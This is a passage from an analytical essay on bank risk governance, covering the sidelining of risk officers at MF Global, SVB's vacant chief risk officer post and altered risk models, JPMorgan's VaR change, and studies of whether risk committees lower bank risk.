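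Until January, MF Global handled Roseman's objection almost as a firm should. The objection reached the people with authority, who set a limit and a date for reviewing that limit. Roseman told Congress that Corzine "allowed me to express my opinion in the board meetings". But by the time the review was due, the firm had a new chief risk officer, who supported a 22% increase in the limit.

Roseman said that his views on risk "certainly played a factor" in his removal, according to Fox Business' *Ex-MF Global Risk Officer Says Ousted After Warnings*. This is a weaker claim than the one in the headline. Stockman, who had worked in finance for more than 25 years, told Congress that he had spent only about nine months at the firm (Stockman (2012), *Statement of Michael G. Stockman*). Members of the subcommittee accused MF Global of hiring him as a "yes man", which he denied, according to the trade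 site Risk.net's *Former MF Global CRO Stockman a 'yes man', Congress charges*.

Stockman's support for a higher limit does not prove them right. He had been in the post for about a month, the increase was temporary, and another competent risk officer might have reached the same view. The stronger evidence against the firm comes from press reports after the bankruptcy, which said that Stockman, unlike Roseman, could not comment on the wider effects of the trades, such as whether they might undermine investors' confidence in the firm. If so, the firm narrowed the role when it replaced Roseman.

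Later in 2012 the House subcommittee reported on the collapse. According to FindKnowDo's *Financial Services Subcommittee Report on the MF Bankruptcy (with Lofchie Comment)*, it described an authoritarian atmosphere in which nobody could challenge Corzine, and found that he had kept his own trading out of the normal risk reviews. Roseman's testimony differs slightly, suggesting that he could challenge Corzine but did not keep his job for long afterwards.

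### How to read a dismissal

Chief risk officers often leave their jobs, so some will leave soon after objecting by coincidence. An example with invented figures shows how much a departure should change an outsider's mind. Suppose 30 of every 100 firms punish a risk chief who objects. Those firms remove 80% of objectors within a year, while ordinary turnover removes 20% at the other firms. If the risk chief objects at all 100 firms, 24 of the punishing firms and 14 of the others lose that person within a year. The chance that a given departure was a punishment is 24 in 38, or 63%. That is about double the initial 30% but well short of proof.

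Now suppose that the successor has no background in risk, and that this happens after 60% of punishments and 15% of ordinary departures. About 14 of the punishing firms and 2 of the others would then fit the description, and the chance that the departure was a punishment rises to 87%.

The second step works only if the two signs are independent, and at HBOS they probably were not. HBOS also replaced Dawson and then Watkins with people from outside risk, though neither Dawson nor Watkins had left after a quarrel. So Dawson's lack of experience is good evidence that HBOS placed little value on the post, but weaker evidence that it was punishing Moore.

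Finding that the objector is still employed is more informative. With the same figures, 6 of the punishing firms and 56 of the others still employ the objector a year later, so the chance that a firm where the objector remains punishes objections falls from 30% to about 10%. A director who wants reassurance should ask for the names of people who objected to something important and still work there, and what has happened to their pay.

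Poor performance is the hardest innocent explanation to test, because a risk officer's work damages the relationships on which others judge it. Moore himself warned that people who raise challenges risk criticism for their style or tone. KPMG criticized his working relationships after interviewing directors and executives, but the FSA said, in a passage Moore quotes, that its own relations with his team had been good. Some risk officers do handle people badly, and not everyone who loses the job is a martyr. One check is whether the complaints come only from the units under scrutiny. Moore told the FSA that he had good relations with every division except retail, which helps his case, but the non-executives' criticism hurts it.

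Five kinds of record would usually settle the matter, or come close:

- The dates of the objection, of the first mention of a departure, and of the notice. At HBOS the gap between a plan that kept Moore and his dismissal was two weeks. A firm that had been discussing a replacement before the objection has a good defence, if it has emails to show it.
- Board and committee minutes, together with the drafts and any requests for corrections. A missing objection means little by itself, since many firms keep short minutes, but a refused correction means more.
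- Appraisals from before the dispute. Someone whose reviews were poor for years is a weak example of retaliation. Reviews that worsen only after the objection, as some of Antoncic's did at Lehman, point the other way.
- The successor's experience, the shortlist, and the old and new job descriptions. A narrower job is as telling as a less qualified person.
- The terms of the exit, including any payment and any promise of silence. Firms often settle weak claims to avoid a trial, so the payment alone proves little. HBOS paid Moore what he calls substantial damages in 2005, under an agreement that kept him from speaking publicly. He broke it in February 2009, after the bank had failed.

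An outsider will rarely get all five, and a journalist may get none. A supervisor can demand them and can also talk privately to the person who left. When the FSA met KPMG in May 2005 to discuss KPMG's report, HBOS's representatives were present.

Moore proposed a rule that would create much of this evidence in advance. A firm could dismiss the person responsible for a key control function only after a full, minuted meeting of the non-executive directors, at which that person had a right of reply, and only with the regulator's approval. Existing rules that require a board's consent to remove a head of risk are narrower and would not have covered Moore, because he was one level below the top.

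### Whether keeping them would have helped

Moore was poorly placed to save HBOS because his dispute was with the retail division. The parliamentary commission estimated that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made the bank insolvent. Smith told the commission that it was hard to challenge the heads of business banking and the corporate division, and her post gave her more reason than Moore to study their loans.

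No one in the risk function had the power to stop those loans either. Dawson told the commission that her role was "not an authority, it was an influence" and that her team had no veto. Group risk staff checked samples of loans after the business had approved them, mainly to see whether it had followed its own procedure. The board had no risk committee, approved growth plans that the divisions had largely written, and received reports that the corporate business was steadily improving. Stronger risk officers might have changed the tone of those reports, but they would still have needed directors who wanted slower growth. Only one of HBOS's non-executives, who arrived in 2007, had ever held an operational job in banking.

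WaMu kept Vanasek until he retired, then hired another experienced risk chief, and went on making the loans under both.

Roseman's case best supports the idea that one person could have made a difference, because the board had listened to him once. Corzine's bet eventually reached $6.3 billion, about 40% above the $4.5 billion limit that the board approved while Roseman was there. On a position of that size, a demand for an extra 5% in cash would be $315 million, $90 million more than at the old limit. If the board had held to that limit, MF Global would have faced smaller demands for cash and might have lasted longer. But the directors had already approved a $4.5 billion bet with Roseman in the room.

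## Check who fills the post and who controls the measurement: Silicon Valley Bank and JPMorgan

HBOS, Washington Mutual and MF Global always had someone in the top risk post, though not always the right person. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, had no working CRO from April to December 2022, and its customers ran on it in March 2023. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, the unit that lost about $6 billion in 2012, had a risk chief, limits and a daily VaR figure, but early that year the unit switched to a new model that roughly halved the figure.

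Neither bank had to overrule a risk officer to get the result it wanted, so a director who looks only for overridden objections would miss both cases. The director could also ask who fills the post, with what standing and staff, and who can change how the firm measures its risk.

### A bank that depended on low interest rates

SVB's assets grew by 271% between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, while the banking industry's grew by 29%, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. The money came from start-ups that had just raised funds from investors. By the end of 2022, 94% of SVB's deposits were above the insured amount, compared with 41% at similar banks, so most customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

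SVB put much of the money into government-backed mortgage bonds with ten years or more to run. The borrowers were safe, but the bonds would lose value if interest rates rose. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when rates rise by one percentage point. The bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each one-point rise cut their value by about 6%. Accounting rules let SVB show them at their original cost, and its capital ratio looked better than its peers'.

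SVB's staff measured interest rate risk in two ways. One was an estimate of how much the bank would earn over the next year if rates moved. This estimate went up when rates rose because most deposits paid no interest. The other, economic value of equity (EVE), is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. Higher rates hurt SVB badly on this measure. The bank had broken its EVE limits on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review.

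The board's statement of risk appetite included the earnings measure but not EVE. Staff reported the EVE breaches to the board's risk committee, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew about them.

### Two breaches, two new assumptions

A bank has to guess how long its customers will leave their money on deposit, and EVE depends heavily on the guess. When rates rise, low-interest deposits become more valuable to the bank, and the longer the customers stay, the larger the gain. The bank therefore assigns deposits a duration too, although they have no maturity date.

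A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and an EVE of $10 billion. Its assets have a duration of 4 years, and its limit allows EVE to fall by at most 15% if rates rise by one point. If staff assume that deposits have a duration of 2 years, the rate rise reduces the value of the assets by $4 billion and the value of the deposits by $1.8 billion, so EVE falls by $2.2 billion, or 22%, which breaches the limit. If staff assume 3 years, the value of the deposits falls by $2.7 billion and EVE falls by 13%, which is within the limit.

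SVB's managers made a change of this kind in April 2022, after a consultant's study and some analysis of their own. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, the most detailed part of the review on this point, calls the change poorly supported because many of the deposits were recent, SVB had little history with them, and customers move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. The new assumption helped only temporarily. Rates kept rising, customers moved money into interest-bearing accounts, and SVB broke its EVE limits again.

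In March 2022 the managers also began to close the bank's hedges, contracts that protected it by paying out when rates rose, and took the profits. By July they had closed the rest. They worried that a recession would bring rates down and reduce the bank's earnings.

SVB then did something similar with its liquidity stress test, an estimate of whether the bank could pay its customers in a crisis. At the end of August 2022 the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October managers changed how they treated unused credit lines and payments within the day, which cut the cash the test required by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. Those changes would have reduced the August shortfall to about $5 billion. Fed examiners later assumed that customers would withdraw in the first month the money SVB expected to lose in the second and third. In the worst case this added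 $27 billion of withdrawals, so the result depended far more on the assumption than on the assets SVB held.

These changes may have an innocent explanation. Banks have to update their models, and SVB had only just introduced this stress test because supervisors had criticized the old one. The reviewers could not establish why managers made the October changes. The FDIC, which took over the failed bank, alleges that officers manipulated the assumptions in the risk models to mask breaches, as Banking Dive reported. A director can see the problem without knowing the motive, because the changes came when SVB was over a limit or short of cash, and they made the figures look better.

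### Eight months without a risk chief

In early 2022 SVB and its supervisors both concluded that the bank's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, lacked the experience a large bank needs. She and the rest of management had failed to notice that a year-long programme to meet the Fed's stricter rules was not working. In February the chief executive, Gregory Becker, told supervisors that he intended to replace her.

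This makes SVB very different from Lehman, which replaced a respected economist who wanted lower limits. SVB had a defensible reason for the change, but it let one CRO go before finding another. The table shows the vacancy alongside what the bank did that year.

| 2022 | Who led the risk function | What happened at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| March | Izurieta, on her way out | Managers began to close the hedges |
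| April | Izurieta stopped working as CRO | Managers lengthened the assumed duration of deposits |
| July | A committee of senior risk officers | Managers closed the remaining hedges, and the Fed's stricter rules began to apply |
| August | The committee | The stress test showed the $18 billion shortfall |
| October | The committee | Managers eased the stress test |
| December | Kim Olson, the new CRO | The bank paid a $294 million dividend to its parent company |

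Izurieta remained an employee until October, according to the company filing described in Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023), so a list of officers might not have revealed the gap. Olson worked from New York, across the country from most of SVB's other top executives.

A committee can issue reports and monitor limits, but nobody at SVB was personally responsible for telling the chief executive or the directors that they were wrong. Many of the committee's members were also new, and in August some were "still completing baseline assessments" of their own areas. SVB had hired people with large-bank experience but had no CRO above them, whereas Lehman had a CRO but left senior risk posts beneath that role vacant.

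The risk function had long been weak. In April 2020 supervisors described it as immature and short of authority, tools and resources. The group that monitored interest rate risk acted more as a partner to the business than as a challenger. Internal auditors had found incorrect data and weak governance in the interest rate models since December 2020, but lacked the stature to get these problems fixed.

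### What the supervisors knew

SVB's average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, which brought it under the Fed's rule on the CRO's experience. The stricter rules applied from July 2022, after a transition period. Supervisors could have cited SVB for the CRO vacancy but decided not to, because the bank was looking for a suitable person.

This was humane and probably common practice, but it meant that searching for a new CRO counted as compliance. The rule sets a standard for the person in the post, and supervisors gave the bank no deadline for filling it. They could have asked for temporary safeguards, such as tighter risk limits or an independent review, until the new CRO arrived.

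Examiners also saw the breaches of SVB's EVE limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and in 2020 one of them proposed advising the bank on its failure to escalate and fix them. None of this became a formal finding that the bank had to act on. Supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, partly because it was making good profits.

In May 2022 a larger, stricter Fed team told SVB that its risk management was not effective, and in August it downgraded the bank. The Fed spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its problems, and the bank failed before the Fed delivered it. By then SVB had 31 open safety findings, about three times as many as its peers.

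Newell's complaint that examiners neglect financial risks, in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), was partly about SVB. The new team's decision to postpone an examination of interest rate risk to late 2023, so that it could look at governance and liquidity first, strongly supports him. But the governance examiners were right about SVB's risk function, and the earlier examiners who did look at interest rates let the breaches pass.

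The Fed reviewed its own conduct, using staff who had not supervised SVB. These reviewers noted in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that they had less than seven weeks and the benefit of hindsight. They partly blamed the Fed's policy. After Congress loosened the rules in 2018, the Fed raised the asset threshold for heightened supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed stricter oversight of SVB by at least three years. Fed staff also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

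### What a court found in 2026

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion, so the state regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The FDIC has estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $23 billion.

In January 2025 the FDIC sued 17 former officers and directors, including Becker and Izurieta. Izurieta's lawyers called her inclusion "outrageous", saying she had given sound advice and had stepped down well before the collapse, according to Claims Journal (2025). A judge allowed the suit to proceed that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank’s Failure* (2025), and it was still pending in August 2026.

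A separate case came to trial first. A trust for the parent company's creditors wanted $1.71 billion back from the FDIC, which argued that the parent's own officers had caused larger losses. The former chief financial officer, Daniel Beck, conceded that SVB had taken sustained "excessive risks" by its own definition (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*). The next day he defended the bank, saying that it had consistently received satisfactory ratings and had taken expert advice (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*).

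Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled for the FDIC on 28 August 2026. She found the officers negligent and rejected the argument that the directors' approval protected them, according to Stempel (2026), in *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*. The fullest account of the risk function's part is by Legge, in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit*. Several of the judge's findings bear on it:

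- SVB bought $32.7 billion of long-term bonds in the first three quarters of 2021 while it was over its EVE limits. Its policy required a plan to bring the risk down, and the officers never produced one.
- The officers said they had doubted the EVE model. The judge called the doubts unfounded and a pretext.
- Becker, Izurieta and three board committees knew of the continuous breaches and did not challenge management effectively.
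- Izurieta had "virtually abdicated" her role as head of risk management.

The judge's view of Izurieta calls for some caution. The dispute was between the FDIC and the trust, so she was not defending herself in it, and the case in which she is a defendant is still undecided. The trust can also appeal the judge's ruling.

### Would a CRO have saved SVB?

The vacancy is unlikely to explain most of SVB's losses, because the bank bought the $32.7 billion of bonds in 2021, when it had a CRO. The judge accepted an estimate that the bonds it should not have bought cost the bank at least $4.52 billion, and put the extra loss from closing the last hedges at about $636 million. Only the hedging loss, about an eighth of the total, came from a decision the bank made while the post was empty.

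A strong CRO in 2021 might have made a large difference. The limit had been breached, the policy required a plan, and the risk committee already had the figures. That would have been a stronger position than Antoncic's at Lehman, where the policy let executives raise the limit. But the committee did not act on the figures it received, and directors who ignore a breach in a report may also ignore a CRO who points it out.

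By the summer of 2022 a new CRO could have argued against closing the last hedges, challenged the easier stress test and prepared the bank to borrow in an emergency. SVB did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed that year. The reviewers thought better preparation would probably have made the failure more orderly without preventing it, since no bank of that size could easily find more than $140 billion in two days.

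A long vacancy is still a useful sign, because it is easy to see from outside and hard to explain away. An outsider should ask when the last CRO stopped doing the job, and who has signed objections and which models and limits have changed since then. If nothing important has changed, an eight-month vacancy may only mean that the search was careful.

### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, which held derivatives whose value depended on how likely companies were to default. The press nicknamed one of the traders the "London Whale", and the trades became known as the "whale trades".

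The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and JPMorgan each investigated the losses. The subcommittee's staff spent nine months and reviewed nearly 90,000 documents, according to Compliance Week, before it published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reported that the bank's task force of managers blamed a series of operational errors in the new VaR model for masking losses of more than $6 billion on $100 billion of trades.

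In the usual account of the case, which rests on these two reports, the unit went over its VaR limit in January 2012. The unit's own staff had been developing a new model, and when the bank adopted it at the end of the month, the reported VaR fell by about half and the breach ended. The traders then made the portfolio larger. In May, as losses mounted, the bank went back to the old model.

According to the same account, the unit got its own chief risk officer only in early 2012, and he had not made his career in risk management. His staff formally belonged to the bank's risk function but deferred more to the head of the unit they were checking. Credit Suisse later made a similar appointment when it put a salesman in charge of a risk team.

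The investigators disagreed about whether the model understated risk by mistake or on purpose. The trade site Risk.net headed its article on the Senate findings *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*. (The CRM was another model, used to calculate how much capital the bank needed.) The unit had a motive for understating risk, because it was under pressure to cut the capital that its trades tied up, and a lower risk figure reduces that capital and gives traders more room. The task force's explanation, operational error, is compatible with that motive, because people look harder for mistakes that hurt them than for mistakes that help them.

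### The same portfolio over and under its limit

A model change can bring a desk back under its risk limit, as an example with invented figures shows. A desk has a VaR limit of $100 million at the 95% level. It loses $25 million for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) that credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay over governments, widen. Staff assume that daily moves follow a bell curve, so VaR is 1.645 times the typical daily loss or gain. A typical day's move is 3 basis points under the old model and 1.5 under the new one, so VaR falls from about $123 million to about $62 million.

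| | Old model | New model | New model, after the desk grows to its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per basis point | $25 million | $25 million | $40.5 million |
| Typical daily move | 3 basis points | 1.5 basis points | 1.5 basis points |
| Reported VaR | $123 million | $62 million | $100 million |
| Share of limit used | 123% | 62% | 100% |
| Loss if spreads widen by 10 basis points | $250 million | $250 million | $405 million |

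The desk's positions and its loss on a bad day are the same in the first two columns, but the risk report changes from a breach to 38% of the limit unused. The desk can use that room without breaking the limit, but its loss on a bad day would then rise by 62%. The old model would have put the larger portfolio's VaR at $200 million, twice the limit.

The mistake that commentators most often quote from the task force's report is a spreadsheet formula that divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is always twice the average, so the formula halved every daily move and therefore the volatility calculated from those moves. If a rate goes from 100 to 110, for example, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum.

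Lehman's managers changed the calculation that set the limit, while at JPMorgan the limit could stay the same because the risk figure compared with it changed. A board that receives only the percentage of the limit in use cannot tell either change from a real cut in risk.

### How much an independent check would have helped

The standard test of a VaR model counts the days on which the loss exceeds the VaR. At the 95% level, there should be about 3 in 60 trading days. If the VaR is half what it should be and daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, there will be about 12, so an independent tester would probably see the problem within three months. That might have limited JPMorgan's losses but would not have prevented them, because the traders were adding to the portfolio during those months.

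The test also needs accurate prices. The Senate staff accused the unit of mismarking the portfolio, or recording it at prices that made the losses look smaller. A tester who relies on such prices counts too few bad days, so the people who check the model have to get their prices from a source other than the traders.

A separate team of model reviewers is not enough either. JPMorgan had one, and by the usual account it approved the new model. Like Credit Suisse's credit risk staff, the reviewers had the power to refuse, but the business badly wanted their approval.

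A simpler rule would have worked on the first day. When a bank changes a model, it runs both versions on the same portfolio and rescales the limit by the ratio of the new result to the old one. In the example, the new VaR is half the old one, so the limit falls from $100 million to $50 million and the desk is still at 123% of its limit. If the new model is better, the business can ask for a higher limit, and someone has to approve the extra risk openly.

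Counting bad days would not have helped much at SVB, where the doubtful assumption was about how long customers would stay. A bank finds that out only over years, or in a single day during a run. But its staff can calculate the deposit duration the bank needs to stay within its limit. For the hypothetical bank with $90 billion of deposits and a 15% limit, that is at least 2.8 years. A director given that figure can ask what evidence supports it, and whether that evidence applies to customers who arrived last year.

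JPMorgan easily survived its $6 billion loss and stayed profitable that year, more because of its size and its other businesses than its controls. The same loss would have wiped out many smaller banks. SVB failed two days after it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold, and it had further losses on the bonds it still held.

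## Check the cases against the statistics: do stronger risk functions make banks safer?

Lehman, Credit Suisse, HBOS and the other firms above are well documented because they failed or lost billions, and courts, parliaments and boards paid investigators to read their emails. Banks that stay out of trouble don't get that scrutiny, so outsiders don't know how many of them also overruled a CRO or raised a limit after a breach. A warning sign is useful only if it is more common at firms that go on to fail, and these cases can't show that because they were chosen for their failures or losses.

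Suppose 10 of 100 banks fail, and investigators find a sidelined risk function at 6 of the 10. The value of that finding depends on how many of the other 90 banks, which nobody investigated, also had a sidelined risk function.

| | Sidelining is rare among survivors | Sidelining is common among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Failed banks with a sidelined risk function | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Surviving banks with one | 18 of 90 | 54 of 90 |
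| Chance of failure for a bank with one | 6 in 24, or 25% | 6 in 60, or 10% |
| Chance of failure for a bank without one | 4 in 76, or 5% | 4 in 40, or 10% |

In the first column, the sign raises the chance of failure from 10% to 25%. In the second, it does not change the chance of failure. Someone who read only the ten case histories would see the same six sidelined risk functions in both columns.

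### When a large loss is only bad luck

Sorting banks by their losses can also mislead. René Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State University, argued in *Risk Management Failures* (2008) that a large loss does not prove that risk management failed, because a firm can measure a risk correctly, decide to take it, and be unlucky.

For example, suppose a bank's board knowingly approves a position that each year has a 99% chance of earning $50 million and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The position makes $39.5 million a year on average, and the bank has enough capital to absorb the loss. If 200 banks each hold a separate position like this, about two of them will lose $1 billion in any given year, though their risk officers will have done nothing wrong. Now suppose a careless risk function reports the same odds for a position that really has a 10% chance of the loss. That position loses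 $55 million a year on average, but it makes a profit in nine years out of ten, and in those years nobody investigates.

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) summarizes Stulz's three failures of risk management: not identifying or correctly measuring a risk, not telling top management about it, and not monitoring or managing it adequately. By that standard, Lehman's decision to take more risk, which its board accepted, was not in itself a failure of risk management, but not reporting its stress tests was.

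### What supervisors saw in 2008

Supervisors were the first to compare firms that did well with firms that did badly using inside access to both. The Senior Supervisors Group, made up of agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, talked to the largest financial firms about the early months of the crisis and published its conclusions in 2008. According to Ellul and Yerramilli, the group concluded that the firms that fared better had strong, independent risk functions, and that their senior managers and business heads regularly discussed how much risk the whole firm wanted to take. Some of these firms began to act in 2006, when they could still sell mortgage securities easily and buy protection cheaply.

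The firms that fared worse had relied too much on credit ratings and past prices. Some assumed that the safest slices of complex mortgage-related securities would be as stable as top-rated corporate bonds because rating agencies had given both the same grade. Others held a bond together with insurance against its default and recorded the pair as having no risk because they assumed the two prices would keep moving together. These firms also underestimated how hard it would be to raise cash and did not run stress tests of unprecedented disasters.

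The group could see inside firms in a way that academics cannot. But its members already knew which firms had lost money when they judged whose risk function was strong, and it is easy to find good management at a firm that has just done well. The New York Fed still thought well of Lehman's risk function in May 2008, which is a reason for caution about such judgements.

### An index for 72 banks

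One way to avoid hindsight is to score banks on information that they published before the crisis. Ellul and Yerramilli did this for US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. In the final version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) cover 72 listed companies that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007, and score each of them every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combines six facts from annual reports and other filings:

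- whether the company has a CRO, or someone with another title who does the same job for the whole firm;
- whether the CRO is an executive officer;
- whether the CRO is among the five highest-paid executives;
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay;
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance;
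- whether that committee meets more often than the average risk committee.

They combined the six with principal component analysis, a statistical method that gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. They used a seventh fact, whether the main committee of risk managers reports to the board or to the chief executive, only in an alternative version of the index. In their 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli explained that about a quarter of their observations lacked this information.

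The pay measure is weaker than it looks. Companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and in no year did more than 44% of the companies have a CRO in that group. If a company's CRO was not in the group, the researchers assumed that the CRO earned slightly less than the fifth-highest earner. If a company had no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay or the same assumption. They argue that this makes an effect harder to find, because the true figures were probably lower.

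Their main measure of danger is tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen days). Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the sample.

Across all the companies from 1995 to 2010, an increase of one standard deviation in the index (roughly the difference between an average company and one that outscores five-sixths of the sample) was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. That would reduce the fall on a typical bad day from 4.7% to 4.4%. Return on assets was also higher, by about 16% of its average.

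The differences were larger in 2007 and 2008. Companies that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk and a smaller share of bad loans. Their return on assets was 89% higher relative to the average, a percentage that is large partly because banks earned so little in those years. Ellul and Yerramilli advise being very cautious with the crisis figures because they come from a simple comparison between different companies.

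In the raw data, the correlation between the index and the next year's tail risk is −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Large banks have both higher scores and more tail risk, so higher scores are linked to lower tail risk only after the researchers allow for size and other differences.

Individual scores are an even poorer guide. JPMorgan had the fifth-highest score of the 72 before the crisis and came through it well, but lost $6 billion on the whale trades a few years later. Corus Bankshares had the lowest score, and its bank failed in 2009, but TCF Financial had the third-lowest and survived.

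Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the CRO's relative pay separately from the quality of the board's risk committee. During the crisis, higher relative pay for the CRO was associated mainly with higher profits, while a more experienced and active committee was associated with fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns. This fits the bank cases, where a capable CRO depended on directors who would act on what the CRO told them. But when the researchers compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither factor alone was statistically significant.

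### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk functions

A bank with cautious directors may both take few risks and hire a powerful CRO. Its strong risk function would then be correlated with low risk without causing it. Banks that plan to take large risks may also build strong risk functions to manage them, which would make those functions look less effective than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for evidence on this in the crisis that followed Russia's default in 1998. The banks with the most tail risk that year had lower scores over the next decade and did not raise them faster than other banks did. If weak controls had been an oversight, the losses should have prompted these banks to fix them. They did not, which supports the objection because it suggests that some banks keep both their taste for risk and their weak controls.

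The researchers tried two main ways around the problem. First, they compared each bank only with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting cultural differences between banks. The association became stronger, and a one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's score now went with 13.2% lower tail risk. This method can't separate the effect of a stronger risk function from the effect of a bank becoming more cautious at the same time.

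To deal with that, they needed a reason for a bank's score to rise that was unrelated to the bank's own attitude to risk. Scores rose across the industry between 1998 and 2000, so for each bank they calculated the average rise among other banks of similar size. They then used only the part of the bank's later score that this average could predict. Higher scores still went with lower tail risk.

This works only if the changes at similar banks affect a bank's risk only through its risk function. That is questionable because a 1999 law let banks expand into other financial businesses and may have affected large and small banks differently. The prediction is also fairly weak. The usual test of its strength gave 9.2 for the long sample, below the minimum of 10 that economists commonly look for.

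Other checks give mixed results. In the paper's internet appendix, two alternative versions of the index, one of which includes the reporting line to the board, lose statistical significance when each bank is compared with itself over time. In a preliminary draft from January 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli found that the association shrank when they modelled risk and risk controls as influencing each other. They accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate, and conclude only that changes in banks' caution cannot explain the whole result.

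Malik (2024), in *Risk Governance and Bank Risk of Public Commercial Banks of OECD*, found that banks in developed countries with stronger risk governance had more capital relative to their risks, but acknowledged that the causation may be unclear. Ellul and Yerramilli found the opposite pattern in the United States, where banks with more capital had lower scores for their risk functions. They inferred that banks with more capital feel less need for a strong risk function. Banks also choose how much capital to hold, so neither pattern shows that a stronger risk function makes a bank safer.

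Overall, strong risk functions probably reduce risk somewhat. The evidence for a large effect comes mostly from two unusual years.

### Whom the CRO reports to

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or another executive. Banks that simply had a risk committee showed no such advantage in share returns.

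Their result fits the idea that a risk officer's objection has to reach people who can overrule the chief executive. The caveat about cautious banks applies here too, since a board that wants to hear directly from its CRO probably already takes risk seriously.

The reporting line has also become less informative since then. The Federal Reserve adopted its dual reporting rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis. When every large bank has the same reporting line, an outsider can't use it to tell them apart.

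### Committees that banks had to create

The same law let researchers study what happens when banks have to adopt a structure they had not chosen. It required listed bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets (Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018) to have a board risk committee. Some of these banks already had one, while others had to set one up.

Researchers can compare the change in risk at the two groups. Suppose that share price volatility falls from 40% to 25% at banks that had to create a committee, and from 38% to 23% at banks that already had one. Volatility fell by 15 percentage points in both groups, so the new committees probably did not cause the fall. Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen (2024) made this kind of comparison and also compared banks just above and just below the threshold. They found no evidence in either comparison that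 the requirement had reduced risk. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, suggests that this may be because banks comply with the law but treat the requirements as "nothing more than a nuisance".

More recently, researchers studying listed US banks from 2003 to 2018 treated risk committees created before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as a response to the law. Only 20% of banks with more than $10 billion of assets had a risk committee in 2003, compared with more than 90% from 2014. The researchers detected no reduction in risk from the later committees.

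Banks that had created a committee by choice had lower tail risk afterwards, but their share prices were more volatile overall and their returns were lower. The benefits were clearest when these voluntary committees included members with relevant expertise, such as experience as a chief financial officer or on another company's risk committee. An increase from no such members to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, compared with an average of 0.5% for banks with a committee in 2006. Banks with such members also earned better returns for the risk they took.

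The same researchers found no benefit from risk committees during the financial crisis. Of the 61 large banks in their sample in 2006, 24 had a risk committee, and those 24 did no better than the others in 2007 and 2008 on share returns, volatility or bad loans. Members' expertise made no significant difference either. The test relied on only 77 yearly observations, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also considered only committees, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli's index also includes the CRO's standing.

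### Interviews with committee chairs

In 2017 one of these researchers interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees, 14 of them at banks, for an average of more than two hours each. All 18 who answered the question said their main contact at the firm was the CRO. None described a chief executive who obstructed their access to the risk staff, and none wanted to hand the work back to the audit committee. The researchers concluded that the committees were not rubber stamps.

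The interviews are the best available account of what these committees do, but they are weak evidence about whether the committees can stop a bad decision. The chairs who gave two hours to the research were probably proud of their committees, and few would describe their own as a rubber stamp. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated the frequency of disagreements with management over risk policy at 1.7. Like a short list of recorded objections, that low figure could mean that the committees have influence or that they go along with management.

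The chairs also said that regulatory matters took up a little over half of their meeting time. The researchers used two language models to search the transcripts for signs that committees left enough time for new or developing issues. Where the models found clear evidence, one classified 38% of committees as having enough time and the other 75%, so it remains unclear how many do. If regulators want directors to challenge management, they have a reason to ask how much of each meeting is spent on regulatory matters.

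### Seven similar banks from the inside

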